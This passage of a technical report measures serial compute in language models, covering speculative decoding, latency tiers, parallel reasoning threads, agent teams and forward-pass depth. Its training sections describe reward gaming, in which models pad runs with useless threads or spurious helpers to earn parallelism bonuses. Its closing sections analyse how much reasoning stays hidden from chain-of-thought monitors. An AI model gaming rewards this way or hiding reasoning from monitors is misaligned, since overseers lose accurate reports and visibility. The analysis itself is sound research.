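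Large batches are still the cheaper way to run a model. In Erdil's fuller version, here with speculative decoding, Llama 3 70B with 8-bit parameters could reach 189 tokens per second on 24 chips serving a single request. The setting that best balances speed against price uses seven chips and a batch of 136, and reaches 107 tokens per second. How much speed is worth paying for depends on how the output is used. People read only 4 to 7 tokens per second, according to *SiFAR*, so someone reading a chatbot's reply gains little from faster output, but an agent that must take many steps in sequence saves time at each one.

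The operator doesn't fully control the batch size either. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) infers it from the request rate using Little's law. Under this law from queueing theory, the average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the average time each one takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes six seconds, about 60 are in progress at once. If a batch that large slows each request to nine seconds, the number rises to 90, which slows them further. The same service can therefore be fast at night and slow at midday with no change to its hardware or software.

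### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while a chip waits for data from memory. A small, fast draft model generates the next few tokens, and the main model checks all of them in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The system keeps a drafted token if the main model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, the system keeps it with a probability equal to the main model's probability divided by the draft model's. At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining drafted tokens and replaces the rejected one with a token drawn from a corrected distribution. The correction ensures that the text follows exactly the same probabilities as text from the main model alone.

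Let g be the number of guesses per round, a the chance that the system accepts a guess, and c the time for one draft step as a fraction of one main pass. If acceptances are independent, then:

tokens per main pass = (1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a)

speed-up = tokens per main pass / (1 + gc)

The main model always supplies one token itself, which is why the exponent is g + 1. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. The following figures assume a rate of 0.8, and a draft model that takes a tenth of the main model's time and FLOP per token:

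| Guesses per round | Tokens per main pass | Speed-up | FLOP per token written, relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Rejected guesses in speculative decoding count toward total FLOP, though they may add no time on a chip with idle arithmetic units. Erdil calls the added arithmetic negligible when the draft model takes little compute to run, but that leaves out the rejected guesses.

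Speculative decoding also changes the critical path. When the draft model guesses two tokens per round, a 1,000-token answer takes about 410 passes of the main model instead of 1,000, plus about 820 much shorter passes of the draft model, all in sequence. The token count then overstates how many times the main model ran in sequence, and an outsider cannot correct for this without knowing the acceptance rate.

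Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning*, point out that the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate, however much hardware is available. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the ceiling is 5. In one of their measurements, guessing tokens gave a speed-up of at most 1.4, which they raised to 2.1 by also guessing whole steps of reasoning. The draft model writes several steps ahead, the main model writes its own version of each in parallel, and a third model judges whether the two versions mean the same. This gives up the exact guarantee, because steps with the same meaning can differ in wording. In a preliminary test, they replaced more than half of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning steps with equivalent ones from a smaller model, and accuracy typically changed by no more than two percentage points.

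Multi-token prediction trains a model, or a small companion to it, to predict several future tokens, which can serve as the guesses. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, tested it on a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4.5 billion effective parameters, using a companion model that guessed two tokens at a time. The test ran 360 requests one by one on a single Nvidia A10G card. For reasoning problems, the median speed rose from 97 to 205 tokens per second and the median total time fell from 8.4 to 4.1 seconds, but the time to the first output fell only from 80 to 69 milliseconds. The speed-up came from running fewer main passes per token, not from faster arithmetic in those passes. Each main pass yielded about 2.4 to 2.6 tokens, but the speed-ups were only 1.9 to 2.2 times because guessing and checking also took time. On one prompt, total time improved by a factor of 2.27 and the token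 rate by only 1.91, presumably because the answers were shorter, so total time alone would have exaggerated the benefit.

Speculation helps most when requests are served one at a time. By the simple model, an H100 checking five positions per request runs out of spare arithmetic at about 60 requests instead of 300. In most measurements, the benefit does shrink as batches grow. *AgentSpec* (2026) ran a coding agent on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the EAGLE-3 method gave a speed-up of over 2.5 with one request at a time. When the maximum batch size went above 32, speculation was slower than ordinary decoding. *JS$^2$* (2026) found the same pattern on two kinds of graphics card, though speculation kept its advantage up to larger batches on the more powerful A100 than on the RTX 4090. At a high enough load, even a single guess per round slowed decoding.

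*Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports an exception. Speculation sped up Llama 3.1 8B more at large batch sizes than at small ones, while for Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters, the benefit fell as the batch grew. Long texts may be part of the reason for such differences, because the caches grow with the batch and memory bandwidth can still limit the chip even when it is serving many users. So 32 requests is not a general limit. But a speed-up measured on one request does little to predict the speed-up on a busy service, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, criticize earlier evaluations for relying on research prototypes and unrealistically small batches. In their tests on vLLM, a widely used serving program, the number of accepted guesses varied markedly between requests, datasets and even positions in the same output.

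### One model at several speeds

A user's wait has three parts: queueing, reading the prompt and writing the answer. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes the two usual measures. Time to first token runs from the submission of the request to the first token of output, so it includes both the queue and the reading. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. For an answer of n tokens:

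total time = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

Chat services typically aim to produce the first token in 0.5 to 2 seconds and each later token in 50 to 100 milliseconds. If the first token takes one second and each later one takes 50 milliseconds, a 10-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds, most of which passes before any text appears. A 1,000-token answer takes about 51 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating tokens after the first.

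Developers now sell different parts of this wait separately. OpenAI sells faster token generation. According to its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), chips made by Cerebras run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. If both figures describe the same comparison, the standard speed was about 54 tokens per second. System A's chain of 64,000 tokens would then take about 85 seconds in Ultrafast mode and 20 minutes in standard mode. Google mostly sells priority in the queue for its Gemini models. Its Priority tier sends requests to queues that other traffic can't displace, while Flex requests use spare capacity and may be displaced when demand rises. OpenAI also discounts requests that can wait for hours, according to its late-2026 price list, *Flagship models*.

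| Tier | What the customer pays for | Speed or waiting time | Price relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6.2 Astra | Faster writing | Up to 14 times standard in the GPT-5.6 Sol preview | 3 times, rising to 6 times in March 2027 |
| OpenAI Fast | Faster, steadier writing | Up to 2.5 times standard | 2 times |
| Google Priority | A place in the queue | Seconds | 1.75 to 2 times |
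| Google Flex | A discount for waiting | Target of 1 to 15 minutes | Half |
| OpenAI background requests | A discount for waiting | Within 2 or 8 hours | 30 or 40 per cent less |
| Google Batch | A discount for waiting | Up to 24 hours | Half |

A 64,000-token chain costs $2.56 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price of $40 per million output tokens. In Ultrafast mode it costs $7.68, and will cost $15.36 from March 2027. The chain has the same number of sequential tokens at all three prices.

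Google recommends Flex for agents in which each call depends on the previous call's output. A chain of 20 such calls, at 1 to 15 minutes each, would take between 20 minutes and five hours. In the Batch tier, where each call can take a day, the same chain could take 20 days. Twenty independent calls could go into one batch and finish within a day.

According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, this option produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, but the benefit is not in the time to first token. Someone who sends a long document and wants a one-word answer would hardly notice it. Anthropic also distinguishes fast mode from the effort level, which controls how many tokens the model uses for an answer. Turning on fast mode and lowering the effort level can both halve the waiting time, so elapsed time alone doesn't show which was done. Lowering the effort level shortens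 the wait by shortening the chain of reasoning, and may make the answer worse.

None of these companies describes its serving set-up in enough detail to explain the prices. In Erdil's model, smaller batches and more chips per copy of the AI model both raise the chip time per token, which suggests that they account for part of the premium.

### What a latency figure has to state

A latency figure should come with the interval it covers (time to first token, time per token or total time), the number and type of chips, and the precision of the parameters. Operators know the hardware and precision, but customers often don't, and the nearest substitute they have is the name of the service tier. OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide warns that the system may run some fast requests at standard speed when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. The response names the tier that served the request, so anyone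 timing the service should record that field as well as the setting they chose.

Someone who runs the system can describe load best by reporting the batch size. An outsider can report the request rate, the number of simultaneous requests and the time of day. The lengths of the prompt and answer also affect elapsed time, because of the caches, and so does speculative decoding, whose benefit depends on the text.

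A usable report of speed states a percentile, because a figure given as "up to" is a best case and an average can hide long delays. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives a guarantee for GPT-5.6 Sol of more than 80 tokens per second at the 99 per cent level. Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra has no latency guarantee, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*. Percentiles matter more when calls run in sequence. If 5 per cent of calls are slow, independently of one another, a chain of 20 calls has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one slow call. Parallel threads have a similar problem, because the rest must wait for the slowest one.

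Reports of elapsed time should include the date of measurement, because the speed of a service can change even when the model doesn't. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI made Fast mode quicker for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Fast mode timings from June were out of date by August.

With all this information, a reader can judge whether another installation is likely to have a similar waiting time. To estimate serial compute from that time, the reader also needs the number of tokens or passes.

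## Measuring the critical path of parallel threads and agent teams

A token count gives the length of the critical path only when a model writes a single chain of reasoning. Some newer models split a problem partway through, write several threads of reasoning in parallel, and continue from the combined results. Agents can similarly delegate parts of a task to subagents. In these cases, measuring serial compute requires a separate count, in addition to the total number of tokens or actions.

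### Tokens on the longest path

Suppose a model writes a plan of 1,000 tokens, starts three threads of 2,000, 3,000 and 1,000 tokens, and ends with a conclusion of 500 tokens that draws on all three. It has written 7,500 tokens in total. The conclusion has to wait for the longest thread, so the longest path is 1,000 + 3,000 + 500 = 4,500 tokens. In general:

tokens on the longest path = tokens outside the threads + tokens in the longest thread of each parallel block

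If a thread splits again, the same rule applies inside it. Researchers also call this figure "sequential tokens" or "token latency", although it is a count, not a time.

Dividing the total by the longest path gives 1.67. *ThreadWeaver* calls this ratio the "self-parallelism speedup". It is the limit on speed-up given earlier, W/D, with one token as the unit of work, and it compares the run with writing the same threads one after another.

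An ordinary model would not write the same text, though. It might solve the problem in a single chain of 6,000 tokens, in which case the threaded model is only 6,000/4,500 = 1.33 times as fast. The two figures are related:

speed-up over the sequential model = (total ÷ longest path) × (sequential model's tokens ÷ total)

In the example, this is 1.67 × 0.8. The second factor falls below 1 whenever splitting adds tokens. This often happens because the model has to write out the plan for the split, and threads without access to one another's output may repeat work.

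### What splitting gains over a single chain

*ThreadWeaver* describes an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that splits its reasoning into parallel threads. The model writes normally until it produces a numbered list of independent subtasks. A controlling program then sends the serving software one request per subtask, each containing all the text so far. The threads run at the same time without access to one another. When all the threads have finished, the program adds their text to the main chain and the model continues from there. It may split again later. Because each thread is an ordinary request, the method runs on standard serving software, and an operator can turn the splitting off when throughput matters more than speed.

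On one trigonometry problem, the model used one thread to look for a useful identity and another to calculate the answer numerically. The two approaches agreed after a second round of threads. But when asked how many zeros come at the end of 42 factorial, the model used two threads that largely repeated the same calculation, so the second added tokens but little else.

Training began with 959 solutions that GPT-5 had rewritten into threads, followed by 17,491 correct solutions that the model had produced in the new format. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. For comparison, the researchers gave the ordinary Qwen3 reinforcement learning on the same problems without threads. Average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems was almost the same, at 71.9 per cent with threads and 72.2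 per cent without. The token counts, in thousands, were:

| Problem set | Sequential model | Threaded model, longest path | Threaded model, total | Ratio within the run | Speed-up over the sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| AMC 2023 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
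| MATH500 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Minerva Math | 10.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 1.14 | 1.53 |

The paper's introduction gives speed-ups of 1.14 to 1.53 times, excluding the 2025 AIME. On that set, the gain is 18 per cent when measured by the ratio within the run, but the real gain was 3 per cent because the threaded model wrote about 2,700 more tokens than the sequential one. The ratio clearly overstates the gain on the 2024 AIME and AMC too.

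Minerva Math has the largest speed-up and the lowest ratio. Most of the speed-up seems to have come from writing less. The threaded model used about a fifth fewer tokens in total, so it would have beaten the sequential model even with its threads running one after another. Its training apparently shortened its answers to these problems, and a sequential model might be able to learn to shorten its answers too. The paper instead attributes the speed-up to the many independent calculations and checks in these problems, but those should have produced a high ratio.

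The speed-ups also depend on how they are averaged. The table averages the speed-up on each problem, so short problems count as much as long ones. If one problem falls from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 and another stays at 20,000, the average speed-up is 1.5, but the speed-up on their combined tokens is only 1.05. Across the six sets, the per-problem average is 1.22. Dividing the sequential model's mean token count by the threaded model's mean longest path gives 1.14, which the paper also reports and calls more conservative. This lower figure is the better estimate of the time saved on a whole workload.

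### The ratio as a training target

The ratio becomes more of a problem when a developer rewards it. In *ThreadWeaver*, a correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus for parallel work:

bonus = the smaller of 0.5 × (1 − longest path ÷ total) and 0.2

A wrong answer earns nothing. The bonus depends only on the ratio between the run's total tokens and its longest path, so a model can raise it without saving any time. For example, a correct chain of 10,000 tokens earns no bonus on its own. Running a useless thread of 2,500 tokens alongside it raises the total to 12,500 and earns a bonus of 0.1, while the longest path stays at 10,000.

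An experiment with the training method produced a milder version of this. Training scored eight attempts at each problem against their average. A common variant also divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores. When all eight attempts are correct, their scores differ only in the small bonus, and the division magnifies those differences until the bonus matters as much as correctness would. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the division wrote 30,100 tokens in total and 18,700 on the critical path, a ratio of 1.61. The model trained without it wrote 21,100 in total and 16,900 on the critical path, a ratio of 1.25. The model with the higher ratio had the longer critical path and was less accurate, at 74.8 per cent against 79.9 per cent.

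In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use two kinds of parallel branch. Subtask branches each supply a result that the answer needs. Trial branches are alternative attempts, any one of which might work. After the first stage of training, the model's ratio was 1.27, with 14,100 tokens on the longest path. Reinforcement learning with a reward for tokens in trial branches raised the ratio to 1.71 but lengthened the path to 15,700 tokens. Adding a penalty for long paths shortened the path to 14,500 tokens and left the ratio almost unchanged at 1.72.

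The paper's main claim is that Parason reduces token latency by about 1.7 times, but that figure compares each run with its own total. The extra branches seem instead to have improved accuracy, which rose from 78.3 to 80.4 per cent on average over three problem sets. A more useful test in the same paper compared accuracy with a fixed number of tokens allowed on the longest path, which gives no credit for padding. With 8,192 tokens, a version trained with a reward for subtask branches solved 60.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 41.8 per cent before reinforcement learning.

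### From tokens to seconds

Zhang and colleagues also timed their model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, using Nvidia A800 graphics cards:

| Difficulty | Problems | Total tokens | Longest path | Ratio | Sequential time | Parallel time | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 21,300 | 12,500 | 1.70 | 304 s | 188 s | 1.62 |
| Medium | 11 | 36,800 | 21,200 | 1.74 | 465 s | 336 s | 1.38 |
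| Hard | 6 | 50,300 | 29,000 | 1.73 | 716 s | 487 s | 1.47 |

On the hard problems, the ratio of total tokens to tokens on the longest path was 1.73, but the time fell by a factor of only 1.47. If the sequential runs wrote the same 50,300 tokens, they took about 14 milliseconds per token. At that pace the longest path would have taken 413 seconds, and the parallel runs took 18 per cent longer. Starting the branches, reading their combined text and running several requests at once could all have added time. The longest path still predicted the parallel time far better than the total did.

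The timing test in *ThreadWeaver* used 50 problems from MATH500. Running the threads on four graphics cards took an average of 142 seconds per problem, compared with 162 seconds for a single chain on one card, a speed-up of 1.14. The paper attributes the gap between this and the token-based speed-up of 1.23 to system overhead. The averaging may explain most of the gap, because the mean token counts in the earlier table fell by a factor of only about 1.13. The parallel version also occupied 3.5 times as much graphics card time per problem, although a busy service could give the idle cards other work.

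Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much closer match between path length and time in *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles*. Before planning a route, their driving models fill in a fixed template with fields such as weather, lanes, traffic signs and nearby objects. Some fields depend on others, so the summary of traffic rules, for instance, has to wait for the signs and the lights. In each forward pass, the software writes one token in every field whose prerequisites are complete, so the number of passes equals the number of tokens on the longest chain of dependent fields. The model can't create unhelpful threads because the designers decided in advance what may run in parallel.

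In four set-ups with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this made the reasoning 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as writing the fields in order. In the best case, reasoning time fell from 9.2 to 2.2 seconds. The total time from input to planned trajectory fell by a smaller factor, from 11.3 to 4.7 seconds, because it includes other steps. Gu and colleagues found that, across individual test cases for this model, reasoning time rose linearly with the number of tokens on the critical path. The speed-up was only slightly below the average number of tokens written per pass.

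This is good evidence that longest-path tokens can predict time, but the conditions were favourable. The model's half a billion parameters take up about 1 gigabyte, which the A100 card used in the study can read in about half a millisecond. Yet writing 300 to 500 tokens in sequence took at least 18 milliseconds per token. The card must have been idle or busy with overhead for most of each pass, so it had plenty of spare capacity for extra tokens. The fields also shared one forward pass and one cache, whereas Parason sends its branches out as separate requests. A large model on a busy installation has less spare capacity, so additional branches would slow each pass.

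### Branches of uneven length

System B in the earlier comparison wrote 64 chains of exactly 1,000 tokens each. Real chains vary widely in length, and the vote can't be completed until the longest one finishes. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied majority voting among 64 chains on three sets of competition mathematics problems. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the chains totaled 1.1 million tokens per problem, or about 17,200 each, but the longest averaged 31,900. The ratio of total tokens to tokens in the longest chain was therefore about 35, instead of the 64 that chains of equal length would give.

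Much of that wait was unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues interrupted every chain at regular intervals and made the model give its answer so far. Across models and problem sets, the answer that eventually won first took the lead, on average, when the chains had reached 31 per cent of the longest chain's length. A system can't stop there in practice, because it doesn't yet know that the lead will last. Their method, Parallel-Probe, waits until the majority answer has stayed the same for several checks in a row, and drops chains that keep disagreeing with it. They compared it with two older ways of saving tokens, which draw a few chains at a time and stop once enough of them agree:

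| Method | Tokens on the longest path | Total tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 chains at once | 31,900 | 1,100,700 | 68.6% |
| Eight chains at a time, stopping early | 133,900 | 771,500 | 68.6% |
| One chain at a time, stopping early | 399,100 | 399,100 | 68.6% |
| Parallel-Probe | 21,600 | 824,900 | 68.5% |

Drawing one chain at a time uses 64 per cent fewer tokens than running all 64 at once and has a critical path 12.5 times as long. At 100 tokens per second for each chain, it would take about 67 minutes instead of just over five. At $40 per million tokens, it would cost $16 instead of $44. A league table ranked by total tokens would put this method first, and one ranked by longest path would put it last. (These are simulations using stored chains, so they don't include the delays of a real service.)

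The critical path through trial branches also depends on when the system stops waiting for them. If a system ended a parallel block as soon as one attempt succeeded, the path would run through the quickest successful branch. Parason instead waits for all the branches and adds their text to the main chain, including failed attempts, so its longest path correctly includes the longest branch.

### Critical steps in agent teams

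An agent alternates between writing text and using tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and developers usually count its actions as steps. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a main agent that can create helpers, give each of them a subtask and run them at the same time. It measures such a team by its critical steps. The run is divided into stages, and in each stage the main agent acts and then waits for any helpers it has started:

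critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest helper)

Consider a run of three stages:

| Stage | Main agent's steps | Helpers' steps | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10, 4, 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 8, 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 36 | 21 | 39 |

Dividing the first stage's work more evenly, into 7, 7 and 6 steps, would lower the critical steps to 18 and leave the total at 39. Adding a fourth helper that takes 9 steps would raise the total to 48 and leave the critical steps at 21.

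The main agent's own step count can greatly understate the length of the critical path. For BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi's launch announcement gives limits of 15 steps for the main agent and 100 for each helper. If a run had 15 stages and the slowest helper reached its limit in each, it would have 1,515 critical steps, about a hundred times the main agent's own count.

Moonshot limited critical steps instead of total steps in training and evaluation. This allows an agent to do more within the limit by running helpers in parallel, which a limit on total steps would not.

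*Kimi K2.5* compares the team with a single agent on WideSearch, a test of collecting many separate facts from the web. The score, item-level F1, combines the share of required facts an agent finds with the share of its entries that are correct. The single agent took about three times as long as the team to reach a score of 30 per cent, and about 4.5 times as long to reach 70 per cent. Comparing times at equal scores is fairer than comparing complete runs, which may differ in quality. But WideSearch suits teams unusually well, since looking up one fact seldom depends on another, and tasks with longer chains of dependence should benefit less.

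These results don't establish how well critical steps predict time. The technical report describes the 3 to 4.5 times saving as a reduction in execution time, while the Kimi announcement describes it as a reduction in critical steps, which cuts time by up to 4.5 times. If Moonshot measured only one of these and inferred the other, their agreement isn't evidence that critical steps predict time. The announcement also reports an 80 per cent cut in running time in internal tests, which would be a fivefold speed-up, presumably on different tasks.

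### Rewards for creating helpers

A main agent at the start of training has little reason to use helpers, because its early attempts at delegation tend to go badly and doing everything itself is safer. *Kimi K2.5* calls this habit "serial collapse". To counter it, Moonshot used a reward with three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating helpers) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

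The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first two parts count. Only the main agent learned from this reward. The helpers were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training them all together would have made credit hard to assign, because a good final result doesn't mean every helper did well.

Rewarding the main agent for starting helpers encourages what the report calls "spurious parallelism", in which it starts many helpers without dividing the task usefully. This earns the reward and raises any measure of how many agents are running at once. The second part of the reward, given for subtasks that helpers complete, is meant to prevent this. It should discourage the main agent from assigning subtasks that helpers can't complete, but it could still assign trivial ones. Moonshot reduced the weights on both parts to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counted.

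The limit on critical steps gives some further protection, since creating more helpers doesn't give the main agent more steps to use unless they shorten the slowest branch. But the limit doesn't penalise waste. In the worked example, the fourth helper could spend its 9 steps on nothing useful and the run would still have 21 critical steps, although the waste would show up in the total of 48.

### Critical steps and waiting time

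The critical-steps measure counts all steps as equally long. Suppose that in the first stage of the example, the helper with 10 steps runs quick searches that take 5 seconds each, while the helper with 4 steps tests a large program and needs a minute per step. The first finishes after 50 seconds and the second after four minutes. The formula counts the first helper's 10 steps, even though the main agent has to wait for the second helper. Adding up the seconds along each branch would identify the slower branch, but the result would depend on the installation.

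An agent's running time can include time spent waiting for people and tools. If each of the 21 critical steps takes 10 seconds, the run lasts three and a half minutes. If a person takes an hour to approve one of the actions, the run lasts over an hour, but the model does no more serial reasoning. Slow websites and long software tests also add waiting time. Estimating serial compute from running time requires subtracting these waits, using a log that times the model and its tools separately.

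The formula also assumes that every helper can start at once. The example needs room for only two, because the helpers with 4 and 6 steps can take turns while the third does its 10. With room for one, all 39 steps have to run in order. Large teams are more likely to be slowed by this limit. The Kimi announcement mentions up to 100 helpers. If each took 15 steps and the installation could run only ten at a time, the stage would last 150 steps instead of 15. This is the earlier lower limit, W/p, with work measured in steps. *ThreadWeaver* notes that threads have a related problem, because many short branches mean many separate requests, each of which may have to queue.

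Critical steps can also overstate how much work had to happen in order, because the formula assumes that the main agent waits for every helper before continuing. Suppose the second stage of the example needed results only from the helpers with 4 and 6 steps. A more flexible system could start that stage after 7 steps, while the third helper was still working, and finish the run in 17 steps instead of 21. Critical steps measure the schedule the team followed, which may be longer than the task's dependencies require.

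The customer in the example still pays for all 39 steps, including any whose results the main agent discards, and for the text each helper has to read before it can begin. Discarded work may be a large part of the total on difficult problems. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of nine models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields. For every model, trial branches made up more than half of the steps that could run in parallel. The share was 65.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open model. Many of these trials fail, and running them in parallel shortens the wait for the successful ones but doesn't reduce what the customer pays for the failures.

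## Measuring the depth of a single forward pass

A forward pass is a long sequence of operations, and the sequence is longer in some models than in others. Counts of tokens and agent steps miss this difference because they treat every pass as one step. The length of the sequence limits how much a model can work out between written tokens, so it matters especially to people who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought.

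The obvious measure of a pass's depth, its number of layers, is ambiguous because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, there is no fixed rule for what counts as a layer. A typical transformer layer contains an attention step, a small network that processes each token separately, and several normalisations, which rescale the numbers to a standard range. A developer could count all this as one layer or half a dozen. The parts also differ in length, since attention involves several sums in a row, while a single matrix multiplication involves only one.

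### Circuit depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure called circuit depth. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require. A circuit is a graph of operations, like the graph behind W and D, in which each dot, called a gate, may perform only a simple operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers, for instance by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, and gates that apply a function to one number, such as replacing a negative number with zero. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The circuit depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it.

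Circuit depth therefore depends on what a network computes, regardless of how its programmers divide the work into layers. The limit on size rules out a circuit that is just a giant table listing the answer to every possible input, which would make a very long calculation look shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is practically impossible. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own code describes one such circuit. Published depths are upper bounds, and finding a shallower circuit could lower any of them.

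To calculate a bound, Brown-Cohen and colleagues first mark the points in the computation that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens. Their algorithm follows every path from one readable point to the next, adds up the depth of the operations along it, and keeps the largest total. An operation on each number separately adds 1, summing n numbers in pairs adds log₂ n, rounded up, and moving numbers without changing them adds nothing.

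Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero:

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Removing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
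| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The network performs 47 operations, and its depth, the length of its longest path, is 9. Widening a network increases total compute far more than depth. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, this one would perform about two million operations, but its depth would rise only to 25.

### Depths for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, and also wrote a program that calculates them from a model's code. Both sets of figures are for the longest text each model can handle:

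| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Depth per layer, calculated by hand, ranges only from 173 to 188, so a layer count would have ranked the models in this family just as well.

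The smallest model represents each token by 1,152 numbers. In 22 of its 26 layers, a token can attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and in the other four it can attend to the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens. A hand count gives each of the 22 local layers a depth of 169. Attention contributes 71, the small network 28, and two further additions 2. The remaining 68 comes from four normalisations, each with a depth of 17 (11 for a sum over 1,152 numbers and 6 for six single operations). The 71 for attention includes a fifth, smaller normalisation with a depth of 14, so normalisation makes up 82 of the 169, or nearly half, although it is a tiny part of the arithmetic.

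Each global layer has a depth of 181 at the maximum length, and the steps before and after the layers add 48:

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

The program's figures are about 28 per cent higher because it follows the code as written and misses shortcuts. For example, if the code multiplies six pairs of numbers, adds the products and then adds a constant, the program counts a depth of 5. Treating the constant as a seventh term in the sum reduces the depth to 4. But the program runs in seconds, while a careful hand calculation can take hours and may overlook part of the design.

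The program can be badly wrong about mixture-of-experts models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it on one with 11 billion active parameters and got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than conventional ones. This is weak evidence, because their model had 28 layers while Gemma has 48, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

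The same program later gave the opposite ranking for two Gemma 4 models. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for a conventional model with 31 billion. They explain that the software sorts tokens by expert, so that each expert can process its tokens together, and later undoes the sort. This makes the calculation more efficient without changing its result, but the program counts the sorting towards depth, so 21,235 is probably much too high.

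### Opaque serial depth and the length of an answer

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no readable point. When a language model writes a chain of thought, each token is a readable point, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass. The serial compute of the whole answer includes every forward pass.

Suppose Gemma 3 1B reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes 10,000 more. By the hand calculation, the depth of one pass is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens so far. With the logarithms rounded up, the depth grows by less than 1 per cent, from 4,450 at the start to 4,482 at the end. The critical path of the whole answer grows with every token and reaches about 45 million operations.

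A long chain of thought can therefore involve a lot of serial computation with little of it hidden. Some tasks seem to need more steps in sequence than a single pass allows, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model has to write down part of its reasoning on any such task. A monitor still sees only the written tokens, and may have to guess how the model got from one to the next.

The argument fails if a model can carry unreadable results from one pass to another. Some experimental models feed the numbers from the top layer directly into the bottom layer without choosing a token. If nobody can interpret those numbers, 1,000 such steps form one opaque path about 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. The depth is even harder to bound if a memory stores the model's internal numbers between conversations, because the path can lengthen every time the model reads the memory and writes to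 it again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user choose which points count as readable and suggest two ways to decide. The first is to test whether people, or other models standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from the information at a given point. The second is to consider how the model was trained, since a model that learned to imitate human writing should use words in roughly their ordinary sense unless later training strongly favors a different use.

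### Redwood Research's NLS depth

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace this judgement with fixed rules. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call their measure NLS depth, for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. A step in a computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce the step's outputs by imitating material that people can understand, which may include code, images and sound.
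- The step uses only symbols that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with a set purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
- Developers have not altered the model to treat those symbols as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal numbers.

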